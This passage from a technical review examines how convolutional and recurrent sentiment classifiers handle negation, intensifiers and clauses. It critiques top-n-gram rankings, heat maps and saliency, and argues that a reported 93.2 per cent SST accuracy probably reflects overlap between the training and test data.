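The "too" filter is also weak evidence about intensification. Kalchbrenner and colleagues described "too" as a word that strengthens sentiment, but it usually marks an excess and can turn a neutral or favourable word into a complaint, as in "too familiar" and "too lighthearted". All five 7-grams listed for this filter are complaints, and one of them, ", too dull and pretentious to be", also appears in the list for the "negative" filter. The filter could therefore be responding to "too" only because reviewers use it when they dislike a film.

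### What a ranking leaves out

Each list shows the top five 7-grams from the validation and test sets, which contain 2,693 sentences, or about 35,000 7-grams at the average sentence length. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes a common failure of such evidence, in which the inputs that most activate a unit all share a concept, but many other inputs with that concept don't activate it. This would be true of the "not" filter if it scored highly only when certain words accompany "not". Checking this would require looking at low-scoring 7-grams that contain "not". The lists also omit the n-grams that a filter actively rejects, which Jacovi and colleagues studied four years later.

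People are also good at finding patterns in such lists, even when the unit has no special role. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ranked sentences by the value of a single unit in BERT, a transformer language model, and looked for a common theme in the top ten. For one unit, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs, the top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of bags and pockets.

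Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sets were random. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets chosen by single units, but in only 4 of 29 random sets. However, they also found patterns in 27 of 33 sets chosen by random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the units. The resemblance among a single unit's top sentences was therefore no reason to think that the unit represented anything.

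A first-layer filter is much simpler than a unit in the last layer of BERT, and it gives a 7-gram the same score in any corpus. The top five 7-grams still depend on the corpus, which here contained only film reviews. As a random control, one could here too give a filter random weights, apply it to a dimension of the word vectors in which "not" has a high value, and rank the same 7-grams. If this also produced a list full of "not", the word vectors would explain the original result, rather than the filter's learned weights. Kalchbrenner and colleagues reported no such control.

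They also didn't say how they chose the four filters, and such tidy lists may not be typical. In *Learning Semantically Coherent and Reusable Kernels in Convolution Neural Nets*, Lakshmana, Sellamanickam and colleagues (2016) examined all 300 filters in the version of Kim's network that kept its word vectors fixed, trained on film reviews. The top five n-grams of one filter included both "simply the best family film" and "as the worst and only". They scored each filter from 0 to 1 by how similar its top 50 n-grams were, using word vectors and a sentiment dictionary. Only 7 per cent of the filters scored above 0.6. A low-scoring filter could still do something recognisable. For example, the n-grams of a negation filter might have little in common apart from "not".

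*Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (2019) used top examples more carefully, in networks that read text letter by letter. It took candidate words and phrases from each unit's top sentences, built artificial sentences around each candidate, and measured the unit's response. In *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021), a survey of such methods, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi warn that the artificial sentences are often ungrammatical and that a unit may respond to the repetition in them. This would be a problem for the "not" filter, because many of its top 7-grams repeat a negator.

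No ranking of this kind measures whether the prediction depends on the filter, which Sajjad and colleagues list as a difference between ranking and ablation. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warns that displaying single units encourages people to assume that each handles a separate part of the task. The DCNN calls for particular caution because it adds the outputs of its first-layer filters in pairs before pooling, a step the DCNN paper calls folding, which reduces 288 rows of scores to 144. The "not" filter's scores therefore never reach the pooling step on their own, and low scores from its partner can cancel them.

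### Labelling every filter in a layer

Gong and Ji (2018), in *What Does a TextCNN Learn?*, avoided the problem of hand-picked filters by labelling every filter in their network. The network has three parallel columns, with filter widths of 3, 4 and 5. Each column has two layers of 64 filters, for a total of 192 per layer, and max-pooling comes only at the end. They passed every n-gram in the dataset through each filter and took the three that gave that filter's highest values. If all three came from sentences of one class, they labelled the filter with that class; otherwise they labelled it "other".

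On the TREC questions, 95 filters in the first layer were labelled "other", compared with 51 in the second. Gong and Ji inferred that first-layer filters learn more general features and second-layer filters more class-specific ones. Chance alone does not explain the class labels, which 97 filters got in the first layer and 141 in the second. If each filter's three n-grams came at random from six equally common classes, only about 5 of the 192 filters in each layer would get one.

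Second-layer filters cover more words (5, 7 or 9, in questions that average 10), which naturally makes the class easier to tell from their n-grams, but the extra layer made a difference even with the same number of words. First-layer filters of width 5 and second-layer filters in the width-3 column both cover five words, but 36 of the 64 first-layer filters were "other", compared with only 12 of the 64 second-layer filters. Some of that difference may be duplication. In the first layer, 165 pairs of filters had responses that correlated above 0.6, compared with 1,254 pairs in the second layer, 610 of them in the width-3 column. Many of the class-specific filters may be near copies of each other.

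Some "other" filters matched grammatical templates. The printed examples come from a second network, which Gong and Ji trained on SST with three classes. The top n-grams for one of its width-4 filters were "explores the difficult relationship", "defuses this provocative theme" and "reducing our emotional stake". All three consist of a verb, a word such as "the" or "our", an adjective and a noun. Another filter responded most strongly to genre names, as in "the best sex comedy". Gong and Ji could find no function for many of the "other" filters.

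They did not test negation, and their labels would be poorly suited to detecting it. A filter that responds equally to "not good" and "not bad" could easily have top three n-grams from both favourable and unfavourable reviews, and would then be labelled "other".

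## The 2018 heat-map study of negation, intensity and clauses

Koupaee and Wang (2018), in *Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP*, compared a CNN's filter values for the same sentence with and without "not", a comparison that a list of top-scoring n-grams cannot provide. They drew the values as heat maps, with stronger colours for larger values, and concluded that the network captures negation, intensity and clause composition. They took these phenomena from *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015), a study of recurrent networks.

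### The original phrases and the recurrent networks

Li and colleagues trained three networks on the phrases and sentences of SST: a plain recurrent network, an LSTM, and an LSTM that read each sentence in both directions. LSTMs are recurrent networks with learned gates that control what they keep in memory. On the five-class task, the three networks classified 42.9, 46.9 and 48.8 per cent of sentences correctly, respectively. Each network turned a phrase into a list of 60 numbers, which Li and colleagues drew as a row of coloured bars.

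When a phrase contained "a lot", "so much" or "incredibly", a few of the 60 values became stronger. The pattern for negation was less clear, although some values consistently changed sign. Li and colleagues then placed the phrases on a two-dimensional map with t-SNE, a method that keeps near neighbours together but distorts larger distances. "Not good" and "not nice" appeared among the negative words, and "not bad" was also closer to the negative words than to the positive.

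They explained this by an asymmetry that linguists have described. "Good" is the default end of its scale, so saying that something is not bad does not amount to calling it good. On this reading, the network had learned more than one fixed transformation for "not". But a network that treats "not" as one more negative word would also put "not bad" among the negative words, as the invented network at the start did. Checking whether "not bad" comes out less negative than "bad" would distinguish the two readings, but a t-SNE map is poorly suited to measuring that.

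The results for clauses have a similar weakness. Adding "although it had bad acting" or "but it is too long" to "I like the movie" moved the sentence towards the negative region of the map. Sentences that began with "I hate" stayed very negative when a "but" clause followed. Li and colleagues took this as the same asymmetry. But "hate" is a much stronger word than "like", which alone could make the negative sentences harder to move. "I love the movie" would have been a fairer comparison for "I hate the movie".

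### First-derivative saliency

Li and colleagues also wanted to know which words a prediction rests on. Write $S_c$ for the network's score for class $c$ and $e$ for one entry of one word's vector. The saliency of that entry is

$$S(e) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e}\right|$$

Saliency is how fast the class score would change if an input entry changed slightly, ignoring direction. The method treats the network as approximately linear around the sentence being examined. In "I hate the movie", all three networks had their highest saliency on "hate", and the LSTMs had less on the other words than the plain network did.

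The plain recurrent network correctly classified "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" as very negative, even though almost all the saliency was on the second clause. When Li and colleagues gave the network only "though the plot is interesting", it classified it as positive with high confidence. The negative prediction must therefore have come from "I hate the movie", the clause with little saliency. They reported this as a limitation of the method.

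A derivative measures how sensitive a network is to a word, not how much the word contributed to the prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) makes this distinction and notes that an input's contribution also depends on its value. In a network that adds two numbers, the derivative with respect to each number is 1, whether the number is 0.5 or 1.0, so saliency is the same for large and small contributions. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained small LSTMs on this task. They left the plain derivative out of their results because it performed poorly, whereas the derivative multiplied by the input matched the two numbers perfectly. They also list Li and colleagues among the researchers who had relied only on looking at a few selected heat maps.

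In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) found a further problem with dropping the sign, using the bidirectional LSTM that Li and colleagues had released. In a sentence that calls a film "neither as romantic nor as thrilling as it should be", "thrilling" scored high for the class "very negative", although the word itself counts against that class. They compared these scores with those from layer-wise relevance propagation, which keeps the sign. This method starts from the class score and passes it back through the network, dividing it at each layer according to what each input contributed. By this measure, "not" and "n't" counted against "very negative" when followed by "horrible" or "waste", and in favour of it when followed by "funny" or "good". This is better evidence than the original maps that the recurrent network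 combined "not" with the words after it, although it also comes from chosen examples.

By then, two of the original researchers had turned from saliency to erasing words. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) called saliency's assumption of linearity "overly strong" and instead measured how the probability of the correct label changed when they erased words. Their new bidirectional LSTM gave a better prediction for "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" once they erased "revelatory". Sentences with a concession were one of four patterns they identified among its mistakes.

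### A convolutional network with filters of width 1

Koupaee and Wang's network has one layer of 100 filters, all of width 1, followed by max-pooling and a linear output layer. It learns its word vectors from scratch. They trained it on three tasks: SST with two classes, SST with five classes, and classifying sentences as either opinions about a film or descriptions of its plot.

Koupaee and Wang drew the filter values themselves instead of derivatives. Each word is shown as a row of 100 values, one per filter. A phrase or sentence is shown as its pooled vector, which here can include negative values. They argued that saliency mixes all the filters together, and that calculating it separately for each filter would produce too many heat maps to study. Looking at filter values makes sense in a one-layer network, because the network calculates with them. They also drew one sentence with filters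 of widths 2 and 3, but the network they analysed has only filters of width 1.

To find out which kinds of words matter most, the study averaged the filter values for each part of speech over the test set. For sentiment, adjectives ranked first and adverbs second. For telling opinion from plot, pronouns ranked first, which makes sense because plot summaries are full of "he" and "her". Ranking the parts of speech by saliency gave almost the same order, and on the two-class task the top nine of the twelve categories were identical.

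Koupaee and Wang concluded that the two methods agree on which words contribute. Some agreement follows from the design, because a word's saliency depends on which filters give it the highest value in the sentence. A word that is highest on none has a saliency of exactly zero, and words with high filter values tend to be highest on more filters. The ranking also gives no separate result for negators or intensifiers. Under the usual tagging scheme, "not" and "very" are adverbs, like "beautifully", and "no" is a determiner, like "the" and "a".

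Except in the heat maps for negation, Koupaee and Wang plotted absolute values, so −4 looks the same as 4. Suppose that a filter scores −4 on "dull", 1 on "warm", and lower than 1 on every other word. The heat map shows "dull" as the stronger word, but max-pooling passes only the 1 from "warm" to the output layer. A strong cell can also belong to a filter with almost no weight in the output layer. Koupaee and Wang checked the output weights for one sentence and found that they favoured the same words as the heat map.

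In this particular network a more exact measure was available. Every pooled value comes from one word, so, apart from a constant, the class score divides without remainder among the words:

$$\text{contribution of word } w = \sum_{j \text{ won by } w} W_{cj}\, p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the pooled value of filter $j$ and $W_{cj}$ is its weight for class $c$. This number accounts for both max-pooling and the output weights, and its sign shows whether the word counted for or against the class.

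### Negation

To study negation, Koupaee and Wang drew heat maps for two pairs of sentences. The sentences in the first pair differ only in the word "not". In the second pair, one sentence contains "interesting" and the other "boring". In both pairs, some values changed sign between the favourable and the unfavourable sentence, and the unfavourable sentence had stronger values. Koupaee and Wang interpreted the sign changes as evidence that the network distinguishes opposite judgements.

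Max-pooling determines much of this pattern in the pair with "not". Adding a word can raise a pooled value or leave it unchanged, so its sign can only change from negative to positive. This happens when every other word scores below zero on that filter and "not" scores above zero. The new value is then the filter's score for "not", which would be the same in "the film is not boring" or any other sentence containing the word, so the heat map shows the network's response to the word itself.

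The pair with "interesting" and "boring" doesn't have this constraint, since one word replaces another and the values can move either way. But it involves no negation, and any classifier that had learned the two words would give them different values.

This doesn't prove that Koupaee and Wang's network fails at negation, since the earlier three-filter network classified both "not good" and "not bad" correctly with filters of the same width. Testing their trained network would require comparing its predictions for "boring" and "not boring", but they print no such pair. Even if both predictions were correct, they would show only that the network reacts to words occurring together.

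### Intensity and agreeing clauses

Koupaee and Wang count strong words such as "terrible" as intensification, along with modifiers such as "really". In each of two pairs of sentences, the five-class network classified the weaker sentence as "positive" and the stronger one as "very positive", so their evidence includes predictions as well as heat maps. However, they attribute the difference to the higher values for "love" and "breathtaking", which are strong words on their own. The examples therefore show that the network has learned how strong individual words are, but not whether it has learned the effect of "very" or "really".

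A network of this kind could learn "very" on simple phrases by the same means as for "not". In an example with four filters, A to D, the output layer adds the values of A and C and subtracts those of B and D to get $z$, where a positive $z$ means a positive prediction. The scores for "good", "bad" and "very", in that order, are 0, 2 and 2 for A; 2, 0 and 2 for B; 6, 0 and 0 for C; and 0, 6 and 0 for D.

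| Phrase | A | B | C | D | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| very good | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| bad | 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| very bad | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | −6 |

"Very" makes "good" more positive and "bad" more negative, as it should. If the output layer added B instead of subtracting it, "very" would still raise $z$ by 2 for "good", but it would also wrongly raise $z$ by 2 for "bad". The pooled values, and so the heat map, would be the same in both networks. A heat map with stronger values for "very bad" could therefore come from a network that has learned intensification or from one in which "very" makes "bad" more positive.

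In the study's examples, joining two clauses that agree also strengthened the prediction. The five-class network classified "too slowly" and "occasionally annoying" as negative, and "too slowly and occasionally annoying" as very negative. Koupaee and Wang point out that the joined phrase has higher values in the heat map than either part. When the task was to distinguish opinion from plot, a sentence that joined two facts about a character with "and also" got a higher value for "objective" than either clause alone.

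Higher values for a joined phrase are almost unavoidable, because each pooled value is now the highest over five words instead of two. Suppose the filters have learned nothing, and their values for different words are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The average absolute pooled value is then 0.80 for a two-word phrase and 1.18 for a five-word phrase, so the joined phrase would appear nearly 50% stronger than its parts even in an untrained network.

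The predictions are more informative than the heat map, since higher pooled values don't necessarily move the output towards "very negative". The output layer had learned weights that combined two negative parts into a stronger judgement. Where the unfavourable words of each clause produce the highest values for different filters, the network adds up their contributions, much as a method that counts unfavourable words would.

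### What "although" can change

Contrastive sentences are harder to classify because the network has to give one clause more weight. In Koupaee and Wang's example, a reviewer concedes after "although" that the film "bangs a very clichéd drum at times", then praises its dialogue, music and spirit. The network correctly classified the sentence as positive.

To explain the result, they calculated a pooled vector for each clause and for the whole sentence. Subtracting the unfavourable clause's vector from the sentence's vector was meant to leave the favourable clause's contribution, and vice versa. The clause with the larger contribution then determines the class. Li and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation for their recurrent networks, in which the stronger of the two clauses in a sentence with "though" determines the result.

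With max-pooling, these remainders have a simple form. Call the clauses A and B, and count "although" as part of the clause it introduces. Each filter's maximum over the sentence is the larger of its maxima over the two clauses:

$$p_j^{\text{sentence}} = \max\big(p_j^A,\ p_j^B\big), \qquad p_j^{\text{sentence}} - p_j^A = \max\big(0,\ p_j^B - p_j^A\big)$$

The remainder for B is the amount by which B's value exceeds A's on the filters where B's is larger. Comparing the two clauses' total remainders over all filters is equivalent to comparing the sums of their vectors. Longer clauses have an advantage because their maxima are taken over more words. In the example, the complaint clause has 9 words and the praise clause has 12. Under the same assumption of random values, their average maxima would be 1.49 and 1.63, so the praise clause would have the larger total even if the filters had learned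 nothing.

The comparison also leaves out the output weights. A clause could win most of the filters and still not determine the prediction if those filters have small weights or count towards the other class.

More importantly, the formula cannot represent the relation that "although" expresses. The word adds the same 100 scores to the competition whichever clause it introduces. If the reviewer had put "although" before the praise and ended with the complaint about the drum, the sentence would contain the same words, so the network would give it the same prediction with the same confidence. Koupaee and Wang did not try the reversed sentence. The network could learn that reviews containing "although" tend to be favourable, or that they tend to be mixed, but not which clause to discount. Its correct answer on the original sentence probably comes from favourable words such as "fresh", "energetic"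 and "good-natured", which outnumber the unfavourable ones.

### Where the network went wrong

Koupaee and Wang then examined the two-class network's mistakes, which made up 6.8 per cent of the test sentences, or about 119 of 1,749. They sorted the mistakes by cause into five groups and noted that a sentence could belong to more than one.

The largest group of mistakes, about 40 per cent (fewer than 50 sentences), involves metaphors, such as "If Melville is creatively a great whale, this film is canned tuna". Film critics often use metaphors, and Koupaee and Wang do not report how common they are among the sentences that the network got right, so the 40 per cent does not show that metaphors caused the mistakes. In this example, the word "great" alone may have caused the mistake.

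Other mistakes arose when strong words described the plot rather than the film. The network classified "A resonant tale of racism, revenge and retribution" as negative, although "resonant" is praise. It also classified "A very average science fiction film" as positive. Koupaee and Wang attributed this to the word "science", whose learned vector was close to those of favourable words. They could have tested this directly by erasing "science", as Li, Monroe and Jurafsky did with words in their recurrent networks.

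Koupaee and Wang call the most relevant group "ignoring the flow". It includes a sentence that moves from "a strong first quarter" to an "average second half", and another that says "no number of fantastic sets, extras, costumes and spectacular locales can disguise the emptiness". They say that "no" makes the whole second sentence negative and that the network missed the connection. But that sentence is a strange test of negation, because it denies that the sets can hide the emptiness, not that they are fantastic. A reader has to work out that an emptiness which nothing can hide is a serious fault. The network probably weighed two strongly favourable words, "fantastic" and "spectacular", against "emptiness".

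"Isn't it great?" is a much clearer case. The network correctly classified "It isn't great." as negative, but it gave the question the same label. Koupaee and Wang attribute this to an inability to recognise types of sentence, but the set of words explains it more fully. Potts (2022) shows in a course notebook that the usual format of SST splits "isn't" into "is" and "n't". Apart from capital letters, both sentences then contain the words "it", "is", "n't" and "great", and the two sets differ only in punctuation. If the preprocessing removes punctuation, the sentences are identical to the network and it must get one of them wrong. If it keeps punctuation, the question mark alone would have to turn a negative prediction into a positive one, and it would then push many other questions in the same direction.

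Koupaee and Wang recognised that the problem comes from filters of width 1, which process each word separately and so cannot follow a sequence. They expected wider filters to improve accuracy without removing such failures, but they report no results for wider filters. They also say that CNNs work mostly on the surface of a text and don't extract its meaning. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier statement that the heat maps show the network capturing negation, intensity and composition, which fits the architecture less well than their explanation of the errors does.

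### An accuracy of 93.2 per cent

The network classified 93.2 per cent of its two-class test sentences correctly, which is surprisingly high for such a simple design. Kim's networks, with three times as many filters, reached 82.7 per cent with random word vectors and 88.1 per cent at best.

The two results don't come from the same data. Here are the sizes of Koupaee and Wang's datasets next to those of the standard split, with the training figures from Potts's count of the different phrases in the standard training sentences:

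| Set | Koupaee and Wang | Standard split |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, training | 117,220 | 77,616 |
| Two classes, validation | 825 | 872 |
| Two classes, test | 1,749 | 1,821 |
| Five classes, training | 236,076 | 159,274 |
| Five classes, validation | 1,044 | 1,101 |
| Five classes, test | 2,125 | 2,210 |

The missing test sentences cannot account for the high accuracy. If the 1,749 sentences are a subset of the standard 1,821, the network would still have reached 89.5 per cent even with all 72 missing sentences misclassified.

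The training sets are the more likely cause, because they are about 50% larger than they should be. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for sst* lists 239,232 phrases for the whole treebank, including those from validation and test sentences. Socher and colleagues gave a smaller count, 215,154. Koupaee and Wang's three five-class sets total 239,245, only 13 more than the dataset card lists. They probably took the full list of phrases, set aside only the complete validation and test sentences, and trained on the rest. If so, the training data included labelled pieces of the test sentences.

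Such pieces can be nearly as long as the sentence. Another listing on Hugging Face includes the test sentence "Maybe I found the proceedings a little bit too conventional" and, as a separate phrase, the same sentence without "maybe". In a network with filters of width 1, the two differ only on the filters where "maybe" has the highest activation. If the network has learned the shorter phrase's label, it has nearly learned the test sentence's label too.

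The other results fit this explanation. On the five-class task, the network reached 51.1 per cent, against 45.0 for Kim's network with random word vectors. On telling opinion from plot, where the training set consists of whole sentences, it reached 89.0 per cent against Kim's 89.6. It outperforms Kim's network only on SST. Kim also trained on phrases, so training on phrases does not by itself explain the difference. Koupaee and Wang do not describe how they divided the phrases, so the overlap is inferred from the totals. Even if that inference is wrong, their 93.2 per cent is not comparable with other published results.

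An overlap would also affect the error analysis. If the network had been trained on labelled phrases from the test sentences, such as "not good", it would have made fewer mistakes on those sentences than on new text. The shares of errors due to metaphor and other causes might then be quite different in a properly separated test set.

### Later work

Nobody appears to have published a replication or direct criticism of Koupaee and Wang's study. *Model Explainability in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing* (2021), a review article that briefly mentions the study, includes its own experiment with Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses. Its CNN has 150 filters each of widths 2, 3 and 4, so it could in principle respond to "not bad" as a unit. Yet it put the probability of a bad review at 1.0 for a four-star review that begins "Not bad" and at 0.94 for a five-star review whose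 writer had "never had a bad meal or poor service". "Not disappointed" was among the phrases that counted most towards a bad review.

The review attributes the errors to a joint effect of the words that was too weak to offset their separate effects, especially with a small training set. But this CNN learned to imitate a support vector machine rather than to predict the customers' ratings. The support vector machine received only the average of each customer review's word vectors, which contains no information about word order, and it had made the same mistakes on those two reviews, with probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99. Because training rewarded the CNN for copying this classifier, its errors are poor evidence about what wider filters learn from people's own ratings.

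## Word-by-word filter scores

Koupaee and Wang's filters each covered a single word, so their heat maps could not show how one filter responds to "not" and "good" together. Jacovi and colleagues studied wider filters and split each score by word position, as in the earlier example of "poorly designed junk". This split shows exactly how much "not" raises or lowers a score. Readers can also use the published numbers to work out the scores of some n-grams that the paper doesn't list.

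The networks follow Kim's one-layer design and sort texts into two classes. Jacovi and colleagues trained and tested them on three sets of reviews: about 10,000 film-review excerpts, 225,000 Amazon electronics reviews and 598,000 Yelp business reviews. The networks had 10 or 50 filters, each 2, 3 or 4 words wide. The word vectors came from GloVe, an alternative to word2vec, and training adjusted them.

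### Pooled values that the network can do without

Max-pooling selects an n-gram for every filter, even when nothing in the text scores highly for it. For example, one small network with ten filters correctly classified a review in which a customer wrote that a product "sucked". One of its positive filters (those that count towards the positive class) still took its value of 2.27 from "product sucked was", because every other n-gram in the review scored lower. Jacovi and colleagues call such n-grams accidental, and call those that a filter selects because they score highly deliberate.

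To separate the two, they looked for a threshold for each filter. They ran the network over many texts and recorded the filter's pooled value $p_j$ for each text, and whether the network's prediction matched the filter's class. The purity of a threshold $t$ is the share of matches among the texts that reach it:

$$\text{purity}(j,t) = \frac{\text{texts with } p_j \ge t \text{ whose prediction matches the filter's class}}{\text{texts with } p_j \ge t}$$

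Suppose a positive filter has pooled values of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 on five texts, and the network classifies these as positive, positive, negative, positive and negative. A threshold of 1 has a purity of 3/5, and a threshold of 2 has a purity of 3/4. Jacovi and colleagues used the lowest threshold with a purity of at least 0.75, which in this example is 2.

They then set every pooled value below its filter's threshold to zero. In the network for film reviews, this removed about 44 per cent of the pooled values, and accuracy rose slightly. Results on the electronics reviews were similar. One filter lost 99.99 per cent of its values, so it was evidently unnecessary.

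The thresholds are based on a correlation with the prediction, which is weaker evidence than an effect on it. A filter with a tiny output weight can reach a high purity if it responds to the same phrases as a filter with a large one. Setting the values to zero is better evidence because it changes the network. But accuracy can stay the same while individual predictions change in both directions, and removing 44 per cent of the values at random would show, by comparison, how much the thresholds themselves matter. The 44 per cent figure also depends on the number of filters. In a network with more filters, each one agrees less often with the final prediction, so the same purity requirement removes more values.

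In *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020) object that accidental n-grams still influence the decision. They are right about the unmodified network, where any pooled value above zero adds $W_{kj}\,p_j$ to the score of class $k$. They also point out that the method requires a single linear layer after pooling, because otherwise a filter has no fixed class.

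*SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) uses SHAP values instead of thresholds. A SHAP value is the average change in a prediction when one input becomes known, taken over many combinations of the other inputs. If a class score is a weighted sum of pooled values and the filters are treated as independent, the SHAP value of filter $j$ is its weight times the difference between its pooled value and its average pooled value. A filter that selects an unremarkable n-gram therefore gets little credit.

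### Two patterns in one filter

Jacovi and colleagues call the list of an n-gram's scores, one for each word position in the filter, its slot activation vector.

Even the best n-grams in real reviews rarely score highly in every position. One filter's top n-gram was "still working perfect", which scored 1.58 + 1.22 + 3.62 = 6.42. Choosing the best word for each position separately gives "saves delight invaluable", which scores 9.00 but is not a phrase people write. Across this network's filters, the best real n-gram scored on average 30 per cent less than the best possible one.

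One explanation is that a filter responds to several patterns that rely on different positions. To test this, Jacovi and colleagues grouped the n-grams above a filter's threshold by their slot activation vectors, using a clustering method that finds the number of groups itself. For one positive filter from the Yelp network, it found two groups, with 83 and 17 per cent of the n-grams. The first two rows below come from the larger group:

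| N-gram | First word | Second word | Third word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was super intriguing | 1.01 | 3.16 | 5.84 | 10.01 |
| a well oiled | 0.75 | 3.06 | 4.84 | 8.65 |
| go wrong bringing | 3.97 | 4.12 | 1.81 | 9.90 |
| go wrong when | 3.97 | 4.12 | −0.40 | 7.69 |

Jacovi and colleagues describe the larger group as a determiner, an intensifying adverb and a positive word. This description is loose, because only one of the six examples they print, "a well oiled", begins with a determiner, and "well" doesn't intensify "oiled". But the group does contain clear cases of intensification, such as "am so grateful", in which the adverb contributes a good part of the score.

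The smaller group scores as positive despite containing "go wrong" because Yelp reviewers nearly always write "can't go wrong" or "won't go wrong". "Go" and "wrong" together score 8.09, and the negator lies outside the filter's three-word window. "Things go wrong when it gets busy" would therefore give this positive filter a value of at least 7.69, because it contains the n-gram "go wrong when". The filter even penalizes a negator inside the window, as n-grams with "not" or "n't" in the first position stay below its threshold. So the network has learned that "go wrong" is a good sign, which is correct for Yelp but isn't negation.

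The same doubt applies to an example from Zhao and colleagues, whose network had 150 filters and was trained on 50,000 electronics reviews. In one positive review, "no problems" was among the n-grams that contributed most to the prediction. A filter may have learned to combine "no" with "problems", but it may also give "problems" a high score by itself because satisfied customers mention having none. We would need to see how the filter scores "many problems" to tell which it learned.

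### The search for negative n-grams

A position may also go unfilled because it serves to exclude certain words. To find such words, Jacovi and colleagues looked for n-grams that differed from a filter's highest-scoring ones in only one word but scored below the threshold. They called these negative n-grams.

Some n-grams fall below the threshold only because a strong word is missing. The more interesting ones contain a word with a strongly negative score. The researchers identified these by checking whether the n-gram would pass the threshold without that word's score. With a threshold of 5, for example, "is not good" would qualify because it scores 1.70 but would score 5.10 if "not" counted as zero.

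The printed results come from one positive filter in a network for electronics reviews. Here are some of them, next to the n-grams from which the search started:

| N-gram | First word | Second word | Third word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is surprisingly good | 2.30 | 4.32 | 2.80 | 9.42 |
| is not good | 2.30 | −3.40 | 2.80 | 1.70 |
| is extremely useful | 2.30 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 9.50 |
| is not useful | 2.30 | −3.40 | 3.96 | 2.86 |
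| is extremely limited | 2.30 | 3.24 | −2.80 | 2.74 |
| 'm really pleased | 2.59 | 1.86 | 5.05 | 9.50 |
| 'm not pleased | 2.59 | −3.40 | 5.05 | 4.24 |

The search finds whatever lowers the score most, and only some of that is negation. In this filter, "not" is the strongest of several unfavourable words, and "limited" and "noisy" appear alongside it with scores close to −2.8.

### The same −3.40 before every adjective

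"Not" contributes −3.40 in the middle position whether "good", "useful" or "pleased" follows, because the filter scores each position separately. The negative score makes sense before a favourable adjective, where it removes most of the filter's response to praise.

The same −3.40 for "not" is a problem before an unfavourable adjective. Adding the paper's scores for "is not limited" gives 2.30 − 3.40 − 2.80 = −3.90, well below the 2.74 for "is extremely limited", although a customer who writes that a product is not limited is far more likely to be pleased. Similarly, "'m not upset" scores −1.95 and "'m really upset" scores 3.31. The paper prints no score for "bad", but whatever it is, "not" must lower the total for "is not bad" by the same amount as for "is not good".

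The whole network could still get "not bad" right, because another positive filter could score "not" highly in one position and "bad" highly in the next, and so count the phrase as praise. But this filter cannot supply that evidence, and testing only "not good" would not reveal the difference.

"Not" also has a negative score in the other two positions, with −2.60 in the first (as in "not very satisfied") and −2.49 in the last (as in "'m really not"). So the filter lowers the score of any three words that include "not", whatever the "not" applies to. A "not" outside the three words doesn't change their score. In "I do not think it is surprisingly good", the last three words still score 9.42, and max-pooling passes on the full value.

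### "Very", "extremely" and "surprisingly"

The middle position of the same filter scores the adverb "really" at 1.86, "very" at 2.17, "extremely" at 3.24 and "surprisingly" at 4.32, while "probably" scores −1.66 and "only" −2.82. This order broadly matches ordinary usage, since "extremely" is stronger than "very" and a hedge such as "probably" weakens praise. Koupaee and Wang's examples of intensification relied mostly on strong single words such as "breathtaking", whereas these scores are for the modifiers themselves.

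The scores measure how much each adverb counts as a sign of praise, which may differ from how much it strengthens the next word. "Surprisingly" outranks "extremely", perhaps because reviewers like to say that a cheap product was surprisingly good. "Extremely" adds 3.24 before both "useful" and "limited", but an intensifier would strengthen the criticism in "extremely limited" and move the total further from praise.

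Max-pooling can correct part of this error. Suppose the rest of a review already gives the filter a pooled value of 5. "Is very useful" would raise it to 8.43 and "is extremely useful" to 9.50, so the stronger adverb adds 1.07. "Is very limited" scores 1.67 and "is extremely limited" 2.74. Neither exceeds 5, so the adverb has no effect on the pooled value. In a long review with some praise, "extremely" therefore strengthens only the favourable adjective, but in a very short review with no other high-scoring n-gram, it would wrongly count in favour of the limited product.

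To rate "extremely limited" as worse than "very limited", a network needs negative filters that also give "extremely" a higher score than "very". The printed scores of negative filters don't include this comparison. Training with only two classes also did little to push the networks to learn the difference.

### Less praise is not the same as criticism

Suppressing a positive filter removes evidence for the positive class but adds none for the negative class. "Is not good" still scores 1.70 on the filter, which counts slightly in favour of the product if nothing else in the review scores higher. Suppression can reduce the filter's contribution no lower than zero. Evidence for a negative classification has to come from the network's negative filters or from the constant in the output layer.

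Some of the negative filters do respond to negators. The review that says the product "sucked" also says that it "was not loud at all" and that the lights "didn't work". Four of the ten-filter network's six negative filters selected an n-gram containing "not" or "n't". In "was not loud", "not" contributed 2.85 and "loud" only 0.52. "Not" would contribute the same amount in "was not bad".

In the published examples from electronics reviews, "not" therefore lowers the scores of positive filters and raises those of negative ones, regardless of the adjective. This is why the invented network at the start rated "not bad" below "bad". To handle "not bad" correctly, a network would need, for instance, a negative filter whose score "not" lowers, and none of the published tables includes one. But the tables show only a few selected filters, and Jacovi and colleagues don't count how many filters treat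 "not" each way. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) searched a sentiment network for filters that add evidence for "not good".

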